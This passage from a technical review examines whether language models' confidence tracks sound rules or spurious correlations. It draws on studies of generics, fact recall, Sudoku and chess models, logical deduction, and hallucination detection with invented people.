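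These factors still concern frequencies: how often members of the kind have the property, and how often things with the property belong to the kind. The study's measure of characteristicness, a rating of how far a property belongs to what the kind is, comes closer to soundness. It should be high for "ducks lay eggs" and low for "cars have radios". All twelve models rated properties like laying eggs as more characteristic than merely common or striking ones.

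Characteristicness also affected which generics the models accepted, most clearly in the larger and reasoning models. On the 64 original items about properties, prevalence and cue validity explained only 3% to 24% of the variation in most of those models' acceptability ratings. Adding characteristicness and strikingness (how dangerous or remarkable a property is) raised this to between 33% and 50%, though strikingness contributed little of the increase. For example, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are right-handed. Nearly all the models rated the property as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

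The strongest predictor of acceptability, however, was whether the model judged the statement to be factually accurate. That judgement, together with a judgement of whether the statement was overstated, could account for almost everything that prevalence, cue validity, characteristicness and strikingness explained about acceptability. The models did distinguish truth from acceptability, since they rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate. But it is hard to tell how much of their sensitivity to characteristic properties is separate from a general judgement of truth.

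Unlike Hu and colleagues, Abassy and colleagues also measured probabilities. They gave the six smaller models only the start of a generic, such as "Mosquitoes", and measured the average log-probability of the words "carry malaria". These probabilities matched people's ratings less closely than the models' written answers did. Generics about properties became more probable as cue validity rose. The interaction between cue validity and prevalence had the same direction in every model as in people, but was too weak to be statistically significant. When the researchers put "All", "Most" or "Some" in front of the generic, the most prevalent properties tended to be the most probable after "All", and the least prevalent properties tended to be the most probable after "Some".

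These results suggest that output probabilities reflect something like strength. The results don't test stability, because the predictors were prevalence and cue validity, not characteristicness. The sentences also differ in every word, so their probabilities depend on how common and how long the words are, as Abassy and colleagues acknowledge. Wording can matter even when a prompt states the odds. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (2024) reports that GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two options in the prompt regardless of how likely each was, while Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

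### A direction for characteristic properties

For each factor in the generics study, Abassy and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states of the six smaller models that varied with the model's ratings of that factor, holding the other five constant. They then added this direction to the hidden state as the model read the question about acceptability. To measure the effect, they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

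Pushing along the characteristicness direction raised this expected rating in all six models, by 0.18 to 1.52 points per unit. A push of the same size in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11 points. The factuality direction had a larger effect, 0.59 to 2.50 points. So these models contain a signal for whether a property is characteristic that is distinct from their estimate of how common it is, and this signal can change a judgement.

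A large push along a direction can have effects that the model's normal operation never produces. For example, pushing along the strikingness direction raised the rating in every model, by 0.22 to 0.51 points, although striking properties hardly affected which generics the models accepted. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they swapped the positions of low-rated and high-rated items along a direction, to keep the changes to the size of differences that actually occur between statements. Swaps along the strikingness direction moved the rating by at most 0.07 points, while swaps along the factuality direction moved it by up to 1.8 points in five of the six models.

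Even the characteristicness direction may partly encode how people write. The regression controlled for the model's ratings of prevalence, but nobody counted how often each property appears in the training text. If people write about ducks laying eggs far more often than about Canadians being right-handed, a model could form a "characteristic" direction from that difference in frequency.

### How much could text frequency explain?

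*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares how models encode relations, such as the one between companies and their CEOs, with counts from the training data. The more often the subject and object of a relation appeared together, the closer the model's encoding was to linear (correlation 0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59). A clean internal representation of a fact may therefore largely reflect how often the fact appeared in training.

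Output probabilities also follow counts of word sequences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses Wikipedia counts in a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. That model's scores correlated strongly with the next-token probabilities of Pythia, a family of neural language models.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tests how well co-occurrence counts explain what models learn from speech directed at children, in which some tokens stand for things in the surroundings and others for spoken words. The researchers measured how strongly a thing's presence in the context helped a model predict the matching word. At several points in training, they predicted this effect from how often the two kinds of token occurred together in stretches of 512 tokens. The counts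 explained much of the effect early on. In transformers (the usual architecture for language models) and in Mamba-2, an alternative architecture, later improvements increasingly departed from what the counts predicted. So models can learn associations that simple co-occurrence doesn't explain, but the researchers needed access to the training text to show this.

Researchers could analyse generics in a similar way using an open model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, by comparing principled and statistical properties that occur equally often with their kinds in that data. This would not control for subtler regularities, such as whether "because" or "usually" tends to appear nearby. Krestnikov had tighter control in his arithmetic experiments because he wrote the training text himself. His models favoured truth over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule.

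### Causes and correlations

Spurious correlations often arise when two things have a common cause, so a model that could recognise causal claims would have part of what it needs to avoid them. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) tested four Qwen2.5 models on 100 statements he had generated: 37 causal, 45 non-causal and 18 correlational. Each prompt was a statement, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", followed by "This statement expresses a causal relationship:". Katz compared the probabilities the models gave to two possible endings, such as "True" and "False".

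His measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is also the loss that pre-training minimises. When he replaced "True" and "False" with a rating scale, he obtained a surprisal for every rating. To measure the model's uncertainty, he rescaled its probabilities for the allowed answers to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy. Two answers at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20.

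On average, the largest instruction-tuned model, with 14 billion parameters, correctly classified 77.2% of the statements, and the smallest, with 3 billion, correctly classified 53.3%. Always choosing "False" would score 63%, because Katz counted correlational statements as not causal. The models did better when they rated causal content on a scale: the rating with the lowest surprisal was on the correct side of the midpoint for 80.5% to 89.0% of the statements on average.

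For the correlational sentence "Students who study more tend to get better grades", the models' surprisal was lowest for ratings in the middle of the scale. For a sentence about rain causing a flood, surprisal mostly fell steadily towards the causal end. This pattern looks like the graded confidence that the three-tier claim predicts, but Katz illustrates it with individual sentences. His accuracy figures pool all 100 statements, so it is unclear how well the pattern holds across the 18 correlational ones. Low entropy also did not guarantee a correct answer. In a separate task, the smallest model confidently misread "bug" in a sentence about software.

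More fundamentally, the probabilities are for a label that marks whether a sentence expresses a causal relationship, and "Storks cause births" expresses one as clearly as "Smoking causes lung cancer". A model could do well by associating "caused" with "True" and "tend to" with the middle of the scale. Although the experiment measures probabilities directly, they may reflect causal wording and have little to do with whether the relationship is real.

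*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a stricter test, with six groups of 24 items. In each item, one thing directly causes another, the two share a common cause, or they merely occur together. In one group, the causal wording conflicts with the evidence. Two others have matching word statistics and differ only in the prompt's information about an intervention, so word association alone can't separate them. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "yes" to every item with direct causation and to none of the others. A probe on its hidden states was also right every time, and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

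This is good evidence that a model can use the distinction when the prompt supplies the facts. It doesn't show that the model applied the distinction to its own training data. Given a prompt that describes the moon, the tides and the brightness of the night, a model might correctly conclude that the tides don't light the sky. The same model could still associate surnames with birthplaces because they appeared together in its training text, where no prompt explained the cause.

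### Recalled facts, heuristics and guesses

The closest thing to a three-tier experiment concerns simple facts. A model might correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed PRISM, a procedure for separating these cases, and applied it to GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2. The design is still instructive, though all three models are now old.

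They used seven kinds of fact, such as citizenship and place of birth, and at least five phrasings of each. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five phrasings. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate roughly whether the model could have memorised a fact.

| Class | Subject | Page views | Agreement across phrasings | Surface cue | Example from GPT-2 XL |
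|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real | More than 1,000 | At least five | None detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |
| Heuristic | Invented | None | At least five | Exactly one type detected | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → Ukraine |
| Guess | Real | 1,000 or fewer | Only one | Not checked | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia |

Answers in the exact-recall class also had to be correct. A fourth class contained ordinary text in which the next word didn't complete a fact.

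The heuristic class covers three types of cue: the sound of a name, the wording of the prompt, and overlap between the subject and the answer. Llama 2 relied on the sound of a name when it identified the invented Ha Songmin as a citizen of South Korea. GPT-2 XL relied on the wording of the prompt when it identified Balo Windhair as Canadian, and it tended to give the same country when the researchers replaced the name with "He" or "She". It relied on overlap when it completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The sound of a name is often a reasonable heuristic, but the other two cues are clearly spurious. The class therefore mixes two of the three tiers, and none of the classes contains deductions.

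Saynova and colleagues used confidence to sort the answers, so it can't also be a finding. Guesses have low agreement across phrasings by definition. Recalled facts and heuristics both passed the same agreement test, which doesn't fit well with the idea that confidence separates them. GPT-2 XL also answered consistently about many people and places that don't exist. Still, the test is lenient, since an answer can be among the top three with a low probability, and agreement across phrasings doesn't measure probability.

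For their main result, Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to study how the models arrive at their answers. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject, which lowers the probability of the original answer, then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. For recalled facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the middle-layer MLPs (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) at the last token of the subject made a clear difference. Earlier work had identified these MLPs as the place where models look up facts. For guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, while for heuristics no single position was decisive.

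A second experiment gave similar results. When the researchers stopped the end of the prompt from drawing on the subject, the probability of a recalled answer dropped by up to 80% and that of a guess by about 40%, while that of a heuristic answer hardly changed. Saynova and colleagues also trained a small network to identify which of the four classes an answer belonged to, using the results of causal tracing. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

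These differences could come from frequency alone. The recalled facts concern well-known subjects, the guesses concern obscure ones, and the heuristic answers concern subjects that never appeared in the training text. A model has little to look up about Serok Nuvrome, so the absence of lookup in the middle layers doesn't show that it represents "heuristic" as a separate category. Ruling out frequency would require examples of well-known people for whom the model demonstrably relied on the name instead of the fact. Saynova and colleagues also report that the tracing results within a class depended on whether the answers had high or low probability, so their sorting by agreement didn't fully account for confidence.

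The study does show why correct answers are a poor guide to what a model has learned. In CounterFact, a popular dataset for studying fact recall, GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 items correctly, but Saynova and colleagues found signs of a possible heuristic in 510 of them. When they combined the classes in roughly equal parts and repeated the causal tracing, the average result looked like fact recall, even though two thirds of the answers weren't recalled facts.

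*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) later added a way to describe heuristics inside a model, by expressing parts of the network as explicit rules. One kind of rule promotes "English" when a Canadian city is followed later by "speaks". Another kind suppresses that answer for Montreal, and a third produces a word only when one pattern occurs more often than another in the text. The paper classifies rules by their form, so the classification doesn't show whether a rule is sound. But an exception like the one for Montreal would let a model use a heuristic without applying it everywhere.

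*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The average log-probability per token differed by only about 0.05, so a typical token in one group was about 5% more probable than in the other, and the distributions overlapped heavily. Answers tended to be less confident when the question was about something after the model's training cutoff, so the probabilities did carry some information about whether the model could have encountered a fact. They were much less useful for distinguishing a recalled fact from a confident fabrication.

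## Do probabilities follow the rules in games and puzzles whose rules are known?

Nobody knows exactly how often the training text supported a fact such as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, or how many accidental cues agreed with it. Experimenters can get much closer to knowing this for a puzzle, a board game or a system of logical rules, because a program generates the data or checks every step in it. They can tell which conclusions the rules force, which are reasonable guesses, and which patterns come from a quirk of the data. They can then remove the quirk without changing the rules.

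### The best probabilities in a Sudoku

In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. If an empty cell's row already contains 1, 4 and 6, its column contains 2, 5 and 9, and its box contains 3 and 7, only 8 can go there, so a model that follows the rules should give 8 a probability near 1. If the column contained only 5 and 9 and the box only 7, the candidates would be 2, 3 and 8. When they are equally likely, each should get about one third.

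A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a perfect reasoner could tell which of the three digits is right. A probability of one third is appropriate for a solver that has run out of simple rules and has to guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small transformer on the steps of such a solver. The solver first fills all the naked singles (cells with only one candidate left) in random order. It then places digits that have only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. When neither rule applies, it picks a random cell among those with the fewest candidates and tries the candidates in random order, undoing any that lead to a contradiction.

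The model predicts the solver's next step, and the best probabilities for that step follow from the cross-entropy argument. In the last two rows of the table, the cell has fewer candidates than any other.

| Situation | Best probability for the next placement |
|---|---|
| One naked single | 1 |
| Two naked singles | 0.5 for each |
| First guess in a cell with three candidates | About 0.33 for each |
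| Second guess in that cell, after one candidate failed | 0.5 for each of the other two |

The even split between two naked singles depends on the solver's random order. If the solver always worked from the top of the grid to the bottom, the model could give the upper cell a probability of 1. That pattern would have no exceptions in training, but it would come from how the solver was programmed rather than from the rules of Sudoku.

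A model can also assign a probability near 1 to a digit that doesn't belong in the finished puzzle. After a wrong guess, the solver may fill in several cells with digits that the guess forces before reaching a contradiction. A model that predicts these steps well will be confident in those digits because they follow validly from the guess, even though the guess is false.

### A circuit for forced placements

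The model had eight layers, trained on 2.7 million puzzles and solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow then used probes to find out how it represents the grid. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers, while probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. The model thus accurately represents the facts that the rules refer to.

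To test whether the model uses these facts, the researchers altered its hidden states on 300 grids to represent the next digit as already present in the relevant row, column and box. The model's top choice changed in 99% of cases. When they altered the middle layers, the new top choice was still a valid placement on the original grid about three quarters of the time.

The same probes show that confidence decoded from hidden states can lose its calibration when conditions change, even if its ranking stays accurate. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained them on grids that contained only the original clues, then applied them as the model filled the grid. The share of completely correct readings dropped towards zero, although AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at about 1.0 in the middle layers. Most digits are missing from most rows early on and present later, so the probes' learned threshold no longer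 fitted.

The probability of a forced placement builds up in two stages. Before the last MLP, the right digit already has the highest score of the nine digits in its cell for 98.77% of about 1.07 million naked singles (cells with exactly one candidate left). The last MLP contains 91 neurons, one or two for each cell, that become active when their cell is a naked single. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount. The right digit therefore stays ahead of the other eight, and the cell's scores rise above those in the rest of the grid, so most of the probability goes to the right digit in that cell.

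Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 grids that each had two naked singles. They took the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and replaced their output with its average value. The probability of the right digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score of the other naked single barely changed. The favoured placement must therefore have had a probability of at least 0.59 on average before the change, so the original split between the two cells was somewhat uneven, although they describe it as roughly even, as expected from the random order.

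These neurons represent whether a conclusion is forced, separately from what the conclusion is, and they directly affect its probability. This is close to what one would hope to find if the model's confidence tracks soundness. But the neurons could reflect only how strongly the model learned the rule for naked singles, because that rule had no exceptions in the training data and the test puzzles came from the same collection. The analysis of the last MLP covers only naked singles, so it doesn't show whether the three candidates in a guess get a third each.

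### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

Board games make it easier to separate rules from habits. When people play to win, the rules determine which moves are legal, and strategy determines which legal moves they choose. Sequences of random legal moves follow the same rules but lack the strategic patterns, so they test whether a model's confidence in legal moves is stable without those patterns, as well as how strong it is.

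*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to two existing models, one trained on about 132,000 real games of Othello and the other on about 2.9 million real games of chess. On random sequences, the Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average. Accuracy varied with the length of the sequence and was 88% after 15 moves. So most of what the model had learned about legality from real games also applied to random sequences.

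They then asked whether something inside the model distinguishes the sequences on which it fails. They used attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. Each token here is a move, and the attention matrix $A$ contains the weight that each move gives to itself and to every earlier move. They divided every row by its diagonal entry, which is the same as multiplying by $D^{-1}$, where $D$ is the diagonal of $A$. They then treated the following product as a table of covariances between moves:

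$$C = (D^{-1}A)(D^{-1}A)^{\top}.$$

A standard algorithm uses such a table to infer a causal graph, which shows which earlier moves made a later one possible. The algorithm repeatedly tests whether two moves are independent once it has accounted for certain others. Each test gives a p-value, and values of 0.01 or more count as independence. If the attention matrix reflects a real structure, the p-values for independent pairs should be spread out, and those for dependent pairs should cluster near zero. Rohekar and colleagues measure the spread by entropy and define their confidence score as

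$$R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}}.$$

Suppose we sort each group of p-values into bins, using invented numbers. If the independent group is spread evenly across four bins and the dependent group across two, the entropies are 1.39 and 0.69, and $R$ is 0.69. If the independent group falls into a single bin instead, its entropy is 0 and $R$ is −0.69.

In both games, the share of legal moves rose with $R$. The researchers also removed some of the last attention layer's parallel units, called heads. The model made more legal moves without the low-scoring heads than without the high-scoring ones, which suggests that the high-scoring heads contribute more to following the rules.

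The score $R$ describes the causal graph that the algorithm infers from attention, not the probability that the model gives to its move. A model could in principle give a move a probability of 0.99 on a sequence with a low $R$, and Rohekar and colleagues compare $R$ with the move's legality, not its probability. The relationship between $R$ and legality is also modest. The difference in average $R$ between legal and illegal moves was statistically significant only for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. With the raw attention weights alone, the difference was significant only at a length of 20. Positions with few legal moves might produce both a less distinct graph and more errors, in which case $R$ would partly measure how hard the position is.

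### High accuracy with incomplete rules

A model can make legal moves nearly all the time without having learned the rules. In a game with ten buttons that each jam after 1,000 presses, a model that picks buttons at random makes no illegal move in the first 1,000 steps, even though it has learned nothing about jamming. Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that the accuracy of single predictions is misleading for this reason. They compared whole sequences instead and found that generative models had not learned the true system of states and transitions.

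Their method needs a threshold for how probable a step must be to count as one the model allows. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the model's top choice. They call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound. This use of "sound" describes a whole model, while the soundness of a pattern concerns what the pattern is based on.

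Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six datasets and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with a 99.75% rate would still make at least one illegal move in 100 about 22% of the time.

The researchers then had each model play Black against opponents that always made legal moves. The most effective opponent looked one step ahead and chose the move after which the model gave the most probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. The table shows the results for the model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each figure is the share of 1,000 games in which the model's top choice was illegal at some point.

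| Opponent's moves | Familiar opening, 10 moves | Random opening, 20 moves | Random opening, 40 moves | Random opening, 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| The model's own favourite legal moves | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 38–39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

Against the provoking opponent, the model failed more than twice as often after a random opening of 60 moves as after a familiar opening taken from the training games. Some of the increase may be due to length, since the random openings were also longer. Still, the model looked far more reliable on familiar games than it was elsewhere, as we would expect if it had learned a strong but unstable pattern. The model gave its illegal replies a higher probability than any other move, but that probability could still have been low, so these results don't show how confident the model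 was when it broke the rules.

The training objective partly explains why probability is an uncertain guide here. Balogh and Jelasity point out that in games between good players, an illegal move and a legal but terrible one both have a frequency of about zero, so next-token training on such games gives a model no way to tell them apart. The model can therefore be as confident in a maxim of good play as in a rule of chess. Training on random games removes the strategic bias, but the next-token model was still unsound after 10 million of them, failing in 97% of games against the provoking opponent. More data helped against a random opponent, where the failure rate fell from 95% with 500,000 training games to 67% with 10 million.

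They also tried to teach legality directly, by training models to spread their probability evenly over the legal options at each step. Many of these models became extremely unreliable once a game went past 150 moves. The researchers had left longer games out of the training data, so the models evidently came to depend on a length limit that isn't part of chess. On the Lichess data, the model trained this way failed in 91% of games against a random opponent, compared with 11% for the model trained to predict the next token.

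Balogh and Jelasity's results for chess differ from the Sudoku results. They trained probes to decode the position of the pieces from the model's last layer, then had the model play an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. The attack was weak, but when it did provoke an illegal move from the next-token Lichess model, the move was legal on the decoded board in only 19% of cases. In the other 81%, the hidden state contained enough information to rule the move out, and the model chose it anyway. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the models. But their probes read only the last layer, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow intervened at every layer of the Sudoku model. A chess model might use the board in earlier layers and merely carry it along after that.

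### How shortcuts arise in deduction, and what removes them

In logical deduction, an experimenter can measure the accidental cues themselves. Each problem in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* consists of facts, if-then rules and a query. For example, the query C is provable in two steps from the fact A and the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C". Some rules have two or three conditions.

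Randomly generated logic problems contain shortcuts. A problem with more rules offers more ways to reach the query, so the number of rules correlates with whether the query can be proved, even though counting the rules doesn't prove it. The count helps only a model that can't complete the proof.

Attempts to balance the data can create shortcuts too. Earlier work balanced the problems by how deep a search must go when it works backwards from the query. But most of the unprovable problems in such a dataset are shallow when the search works forwards from the facts, so this forward depth becomes a clue to the answer. To correct this, the researchers balanced the unprovable problems by forward depth.

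To address the remaining surface features, they added the near-identical pairs with opposite answers. They made a provable problem unprovable by removing rules or facts until the proof failed, then adding others to keep the problem equally complex. They made an unprovable problem provable by adding one rule that completed a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. The table shows how strongly three features correlated with provability.

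| Feature | Original problems | Added problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| Branching factor | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

The pairs also make the shortcut expensive for a network to use. Suppose that a linear classifier with weights $w$ has to separate the scores of two problems by at least $m$, and that $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the lists of their surface features. Then

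$$\|w\| \ge \frac{m}{\|\phi_1 - \phi_2\|}.$$

If the features differ by only 0.01 and the margin is 1, the weights need a norm of at least 100. Training usually penalises large weights, which pushes the network towards using something else to distinguish the problems.

The researchers trained eight-layer models on randomly generated problems and tested them on problems with a more hierarchical structure. On problems of the same size and depth as in training, the pairs raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 percentage points, but only if the model also learned to write out proofs step by step. Without that training, they had no clear effect (−0.6 points). The proposed explanation is that a model that relies entirely on a shortcut has little left to learn from when the shortcut disappears. Learning to write out proofs raised the accuracy of direct answers most, by 18.9 points. Letting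 the model read the whole problem in both directions, so that the order of the rules matters less, added 8.4 points.

Even with all three changes, the models were much less accurate on the unfamiliar, hierarchical structure. On problems that need five steps, a typical eight-layer model got 97% right when the structure was familiar and 69% when it was hierarchical, where guessing gives about 50%. In deeper models, with up to 128 layers, direct answers to hierarchical problems became as accurate as written-out proofs, as long as the problems needed no more steps than those in training. For longer proofs, writing out the steps still worked better.

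The same study decoded the probability of the right answer at each layer of an eight-layer model. When every rule has one condition, a network can combine "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", so each layer can double the number of proof steps covered. A proof of six steps then needs about three layers, because $\log_2 6$ is 2.6. In at least three quarters of these problems, the probability had settled by about that point. Combining rules becomes unwieldy when every rule has three conditions, and in those problems the probability settled only after about as many layers as the proof had steps.

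So the decoded confidence grew at about the pace real deduction would require. Counting the rules wouldn't require more layers for longer proofs. But the tests on unfamiliar problems measure accuracy, not calibration, so they don't show whether the models were less confident on the 31% of hierarchical five-step problems they got wrong.

### Fabricated arithmetic as a cleaner comparison

An experiment could separate confidence in a rule from confidence in a memorised pattern by holding frequency constant. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) describe a design that largely does this in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*. A small open language model first trains on the correct answers to the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Copies of it then train on altered answers to 57 of them. The experimenter tests the copies on those 57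 and on the 24 left out of this second round of training.

Some copies learn a rule, such as the correct sum plus 18. Each has a control copy that learns answers without a rule. For the plus-18 rule, the control learns the correct sum plus a random number from 1 to 18, drawn once for each addition. A harder rule adds 18 when the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17. Its control learns the same answers in shuffled order.

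For the simple rules, each control has only approximately the same range of answers as its rule, though the manual describes the ranges as the same. The sum plus 18 always lies between 20 and 36, while the control's answers can be anything from 3 to 36. A model could therefore learn that answers are always above 18 without learning the rule. The shuffled control doesn't have this problem.

Confidence in an answer is the probability that the model writes the complete answer and then ends the line. The end of the line matters because "2" is also the beginning of "20", so without it the probability of 2 would include the probability of every answer in the twenties. The toolkit computes this probability for each number from 2 to 36 and rescales the results to add up to 1. It uses the same method for every model, so the figures are comparable.

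Each answer appears equally often in the fine-tuning data, whether or not it follows a rule. If a model were more confident in the rule's answers than in the control's on the 57 familiar additions, frequency in that data couldn't explain the difference. But confidence in both might end up near 1, because the standard settings repeat every example 20 times and pass through the data ten times, so an experimenter would probably need to measure it earlier in training. On the 24 new additions, the control shows how often a model produces the expected answer by chance.

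With only 24 additions, the results would be imprecise. Even if a model answered all 24 according to the rule, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate would extend down to 86%. One run also tests only one model and one random split.

Marques and colleagues' manual describes a method but reports no results, so it gives no evidence on whether confidence differs between rules and controls. The rules are also false as arithmetic, like the coherent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments, so higher confidence in them would reflect regularity rather than truth. The new additions use the same digits and wording as the familiar ones, so they test only whether a rule extends to new cases. A test of stability would have to change something else, such as the size of the numbers or the wording of the question.

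## How confident are models when a spurious correlation leads them wrong?

Marques and colleagues proposed holding frequency constant and varying whether the answers follow a rule. Wang and colleagues instead kept the kinds of fact constant and varied how well a person's surname predicted them. They checked whether signals inside the model could still separate people it had learned about from people it had never encountered. The more predictive the surname was, the worse the signals separated the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations make the usual ways of detecting hallucinations fail, but a perfectly calibrated model would produce much of the same result.

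### Invented people with informative surnames

The experiment uses profiles of 20,000 invented people. Each person has a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. In one biography, Gracie Tessa Howell was born in Camden, New Jersey, and studies biomedical engineering.

A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correlation. A fixed table links every surname to a value, such as a city. With probability ρ, each person gets the value linked to their surname, and otherwise the program picks at random from all possible values. The surname therefore carries no information when ρ = 0 and fully determines the value when ρ = 1.

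Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 of these people. Each person had 50 differently worded biographies, and training passed through the text four times, so each model processed about 200 biographies per person. The models then learned to answer questions from 30 question-answer pairs for each of 5,000 of these people.

For the test, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training text and made a second version of each by changing the middle name, which produced a person the model had never encountered. The model answered questions about the birthplaces of both groups, and a detector had to tell the groups apart. The detectors used several kinds of signal:

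- perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability per token (the $T$-th root from the first section), so that high values mean low confidence;
- the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, for the whole answer or within a sliding window;
- a score computed from the attention weights;
- linear probes on the hidden states.

At ρ = 0, some detectors separated the groups well. As ρ rose, detection got worse by every reported measure, including AUROC, and at ρ = 0.9 most detectors were no longer reliable. The models' answers about unfamiliar people also matched the surname table more often as ρ rose, which confirms that the models were using the surname.

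The same thing happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues continued its training on web pages mixed with versions of the biographies that another model had rewritten to sound more natural. The unfamiliar people in this experiment had random names instead of altered middle names, so the result doesn't depend on near-copies of familiar people.

Another version of the experiment tied the wording of questions to an attribute such as a person's profession. Without this correlation, perplexity separated familiar from unfamiliar people almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. The AUROC dropped steeply as the correlation grew, and most of the other detectors got worse too.

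### How confident should a guesser be?

Suppose that an attribute has $K$ equally common values and that a guesser knows the surname table but has never come across the person. The table's answer is right with probability

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

The second term accounts for random picks, which match the table by chance once in $K$ times. For ρ = 0.9 and $K = 10$, the probability is 0.91. The next table gives the best possible confidence for several values of ρ, along with the perplexity and entropy that a detector would measure if the answer were a single token. A fact that the model has memorised perfectly would have a confidence of 1, a perplexity of 1 and an entropy of 0.

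| ρ | Probability of the surname's answer | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 1.01 | 0.07 |

High confidence is therefore correct at ρ = 0.9. If the same program generated 1,000 new people, the surname would give the right answer for about 910 of them. A model that answered from the surname and assigned 0.91 to every answer would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But as with the model in the first section that always assigns 0.7, its confidence would not distinguish the 90 or so wrong answers from the right ones.

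Wang and colleagues gave their detectors the slightly different task of separating familiar people from unfamiliar ones. With an ideal model, they could still do this at ρ = 0.9, because the model would give a confidence of 1 to every memorised fact and 0.91 to every guess, and any threshold in between would work. However, the gap between the two shrinks from 0.90 at ρ = 0 to 0.09 at ρ = 0.9. Real models are more confident in some memorised facts than in others, and if their confidence varies by a tenth, detection hardly suffers at ρ = 0 but breaks down at ρ = 0.9.

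Memorising also reduces the loss by less as ρ rises. A model that uses only the surname has an average loss equal to the entropy in the table, and memorising the person's value brings that loss to zero. The reduction per fact is 2.30 at ρ = 0 but only 0.50 at ρ = 0.9. A model trained at ρ = 0.9 may therefore have weaker memories of individuals, which would make familiar people harder to distinguish from strangers. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

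They also measured detection, not calibration. If their models' confidence in answers about unfamiliar people was about 0.91 at ρ = 0.9, it matched the strength of the correlation. If it was 0.99, the models were also overconfident. Either would make detection harder, so the published results can't distinguish the two cases.

### What the test counted as a hallucination

Every answer about an unfamiliar person counted as a hallucination because the person was missing from the training data. The answers could not be checked, since an invented person with an altered middle name has no birthplace. The label therefore shows that the person was unfamiliar, not that the answer was wrong. It puts an inference that would be right 91% of the time in the same category as a guess that would be right 10% of the time. That is reasonable if one thinks a model should never state the birthplace of someone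 it has no record of.

The altered names make the task harder still. Each altered copy keeps the real person's surname, so a model that follows the surname gives the same city in answer to two questions that differ by one word. At ρ = 0.9, that city is correct for 91% of the real people, so in most pairs the detector has to accept the answer for the real person and reject it for the altered copy. A model might also recall the real person's record by matching the first name and surname. That can't be the whole explanation, since some detectors worked at ρ = 0, where the altered copies were just as similar to the originals.

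It is also debatable whether the correlation in this experiment is spurious. In the invented world, the surname determines the city with probability ρ, including for any new person the program generates. The surname is therefore a stable heuristic with exceptions, closer to the word "awesome" in a film review than to the exclamation mark. Real surnames are less stable predictors, as the contrast between Moscow and Chicago showed.

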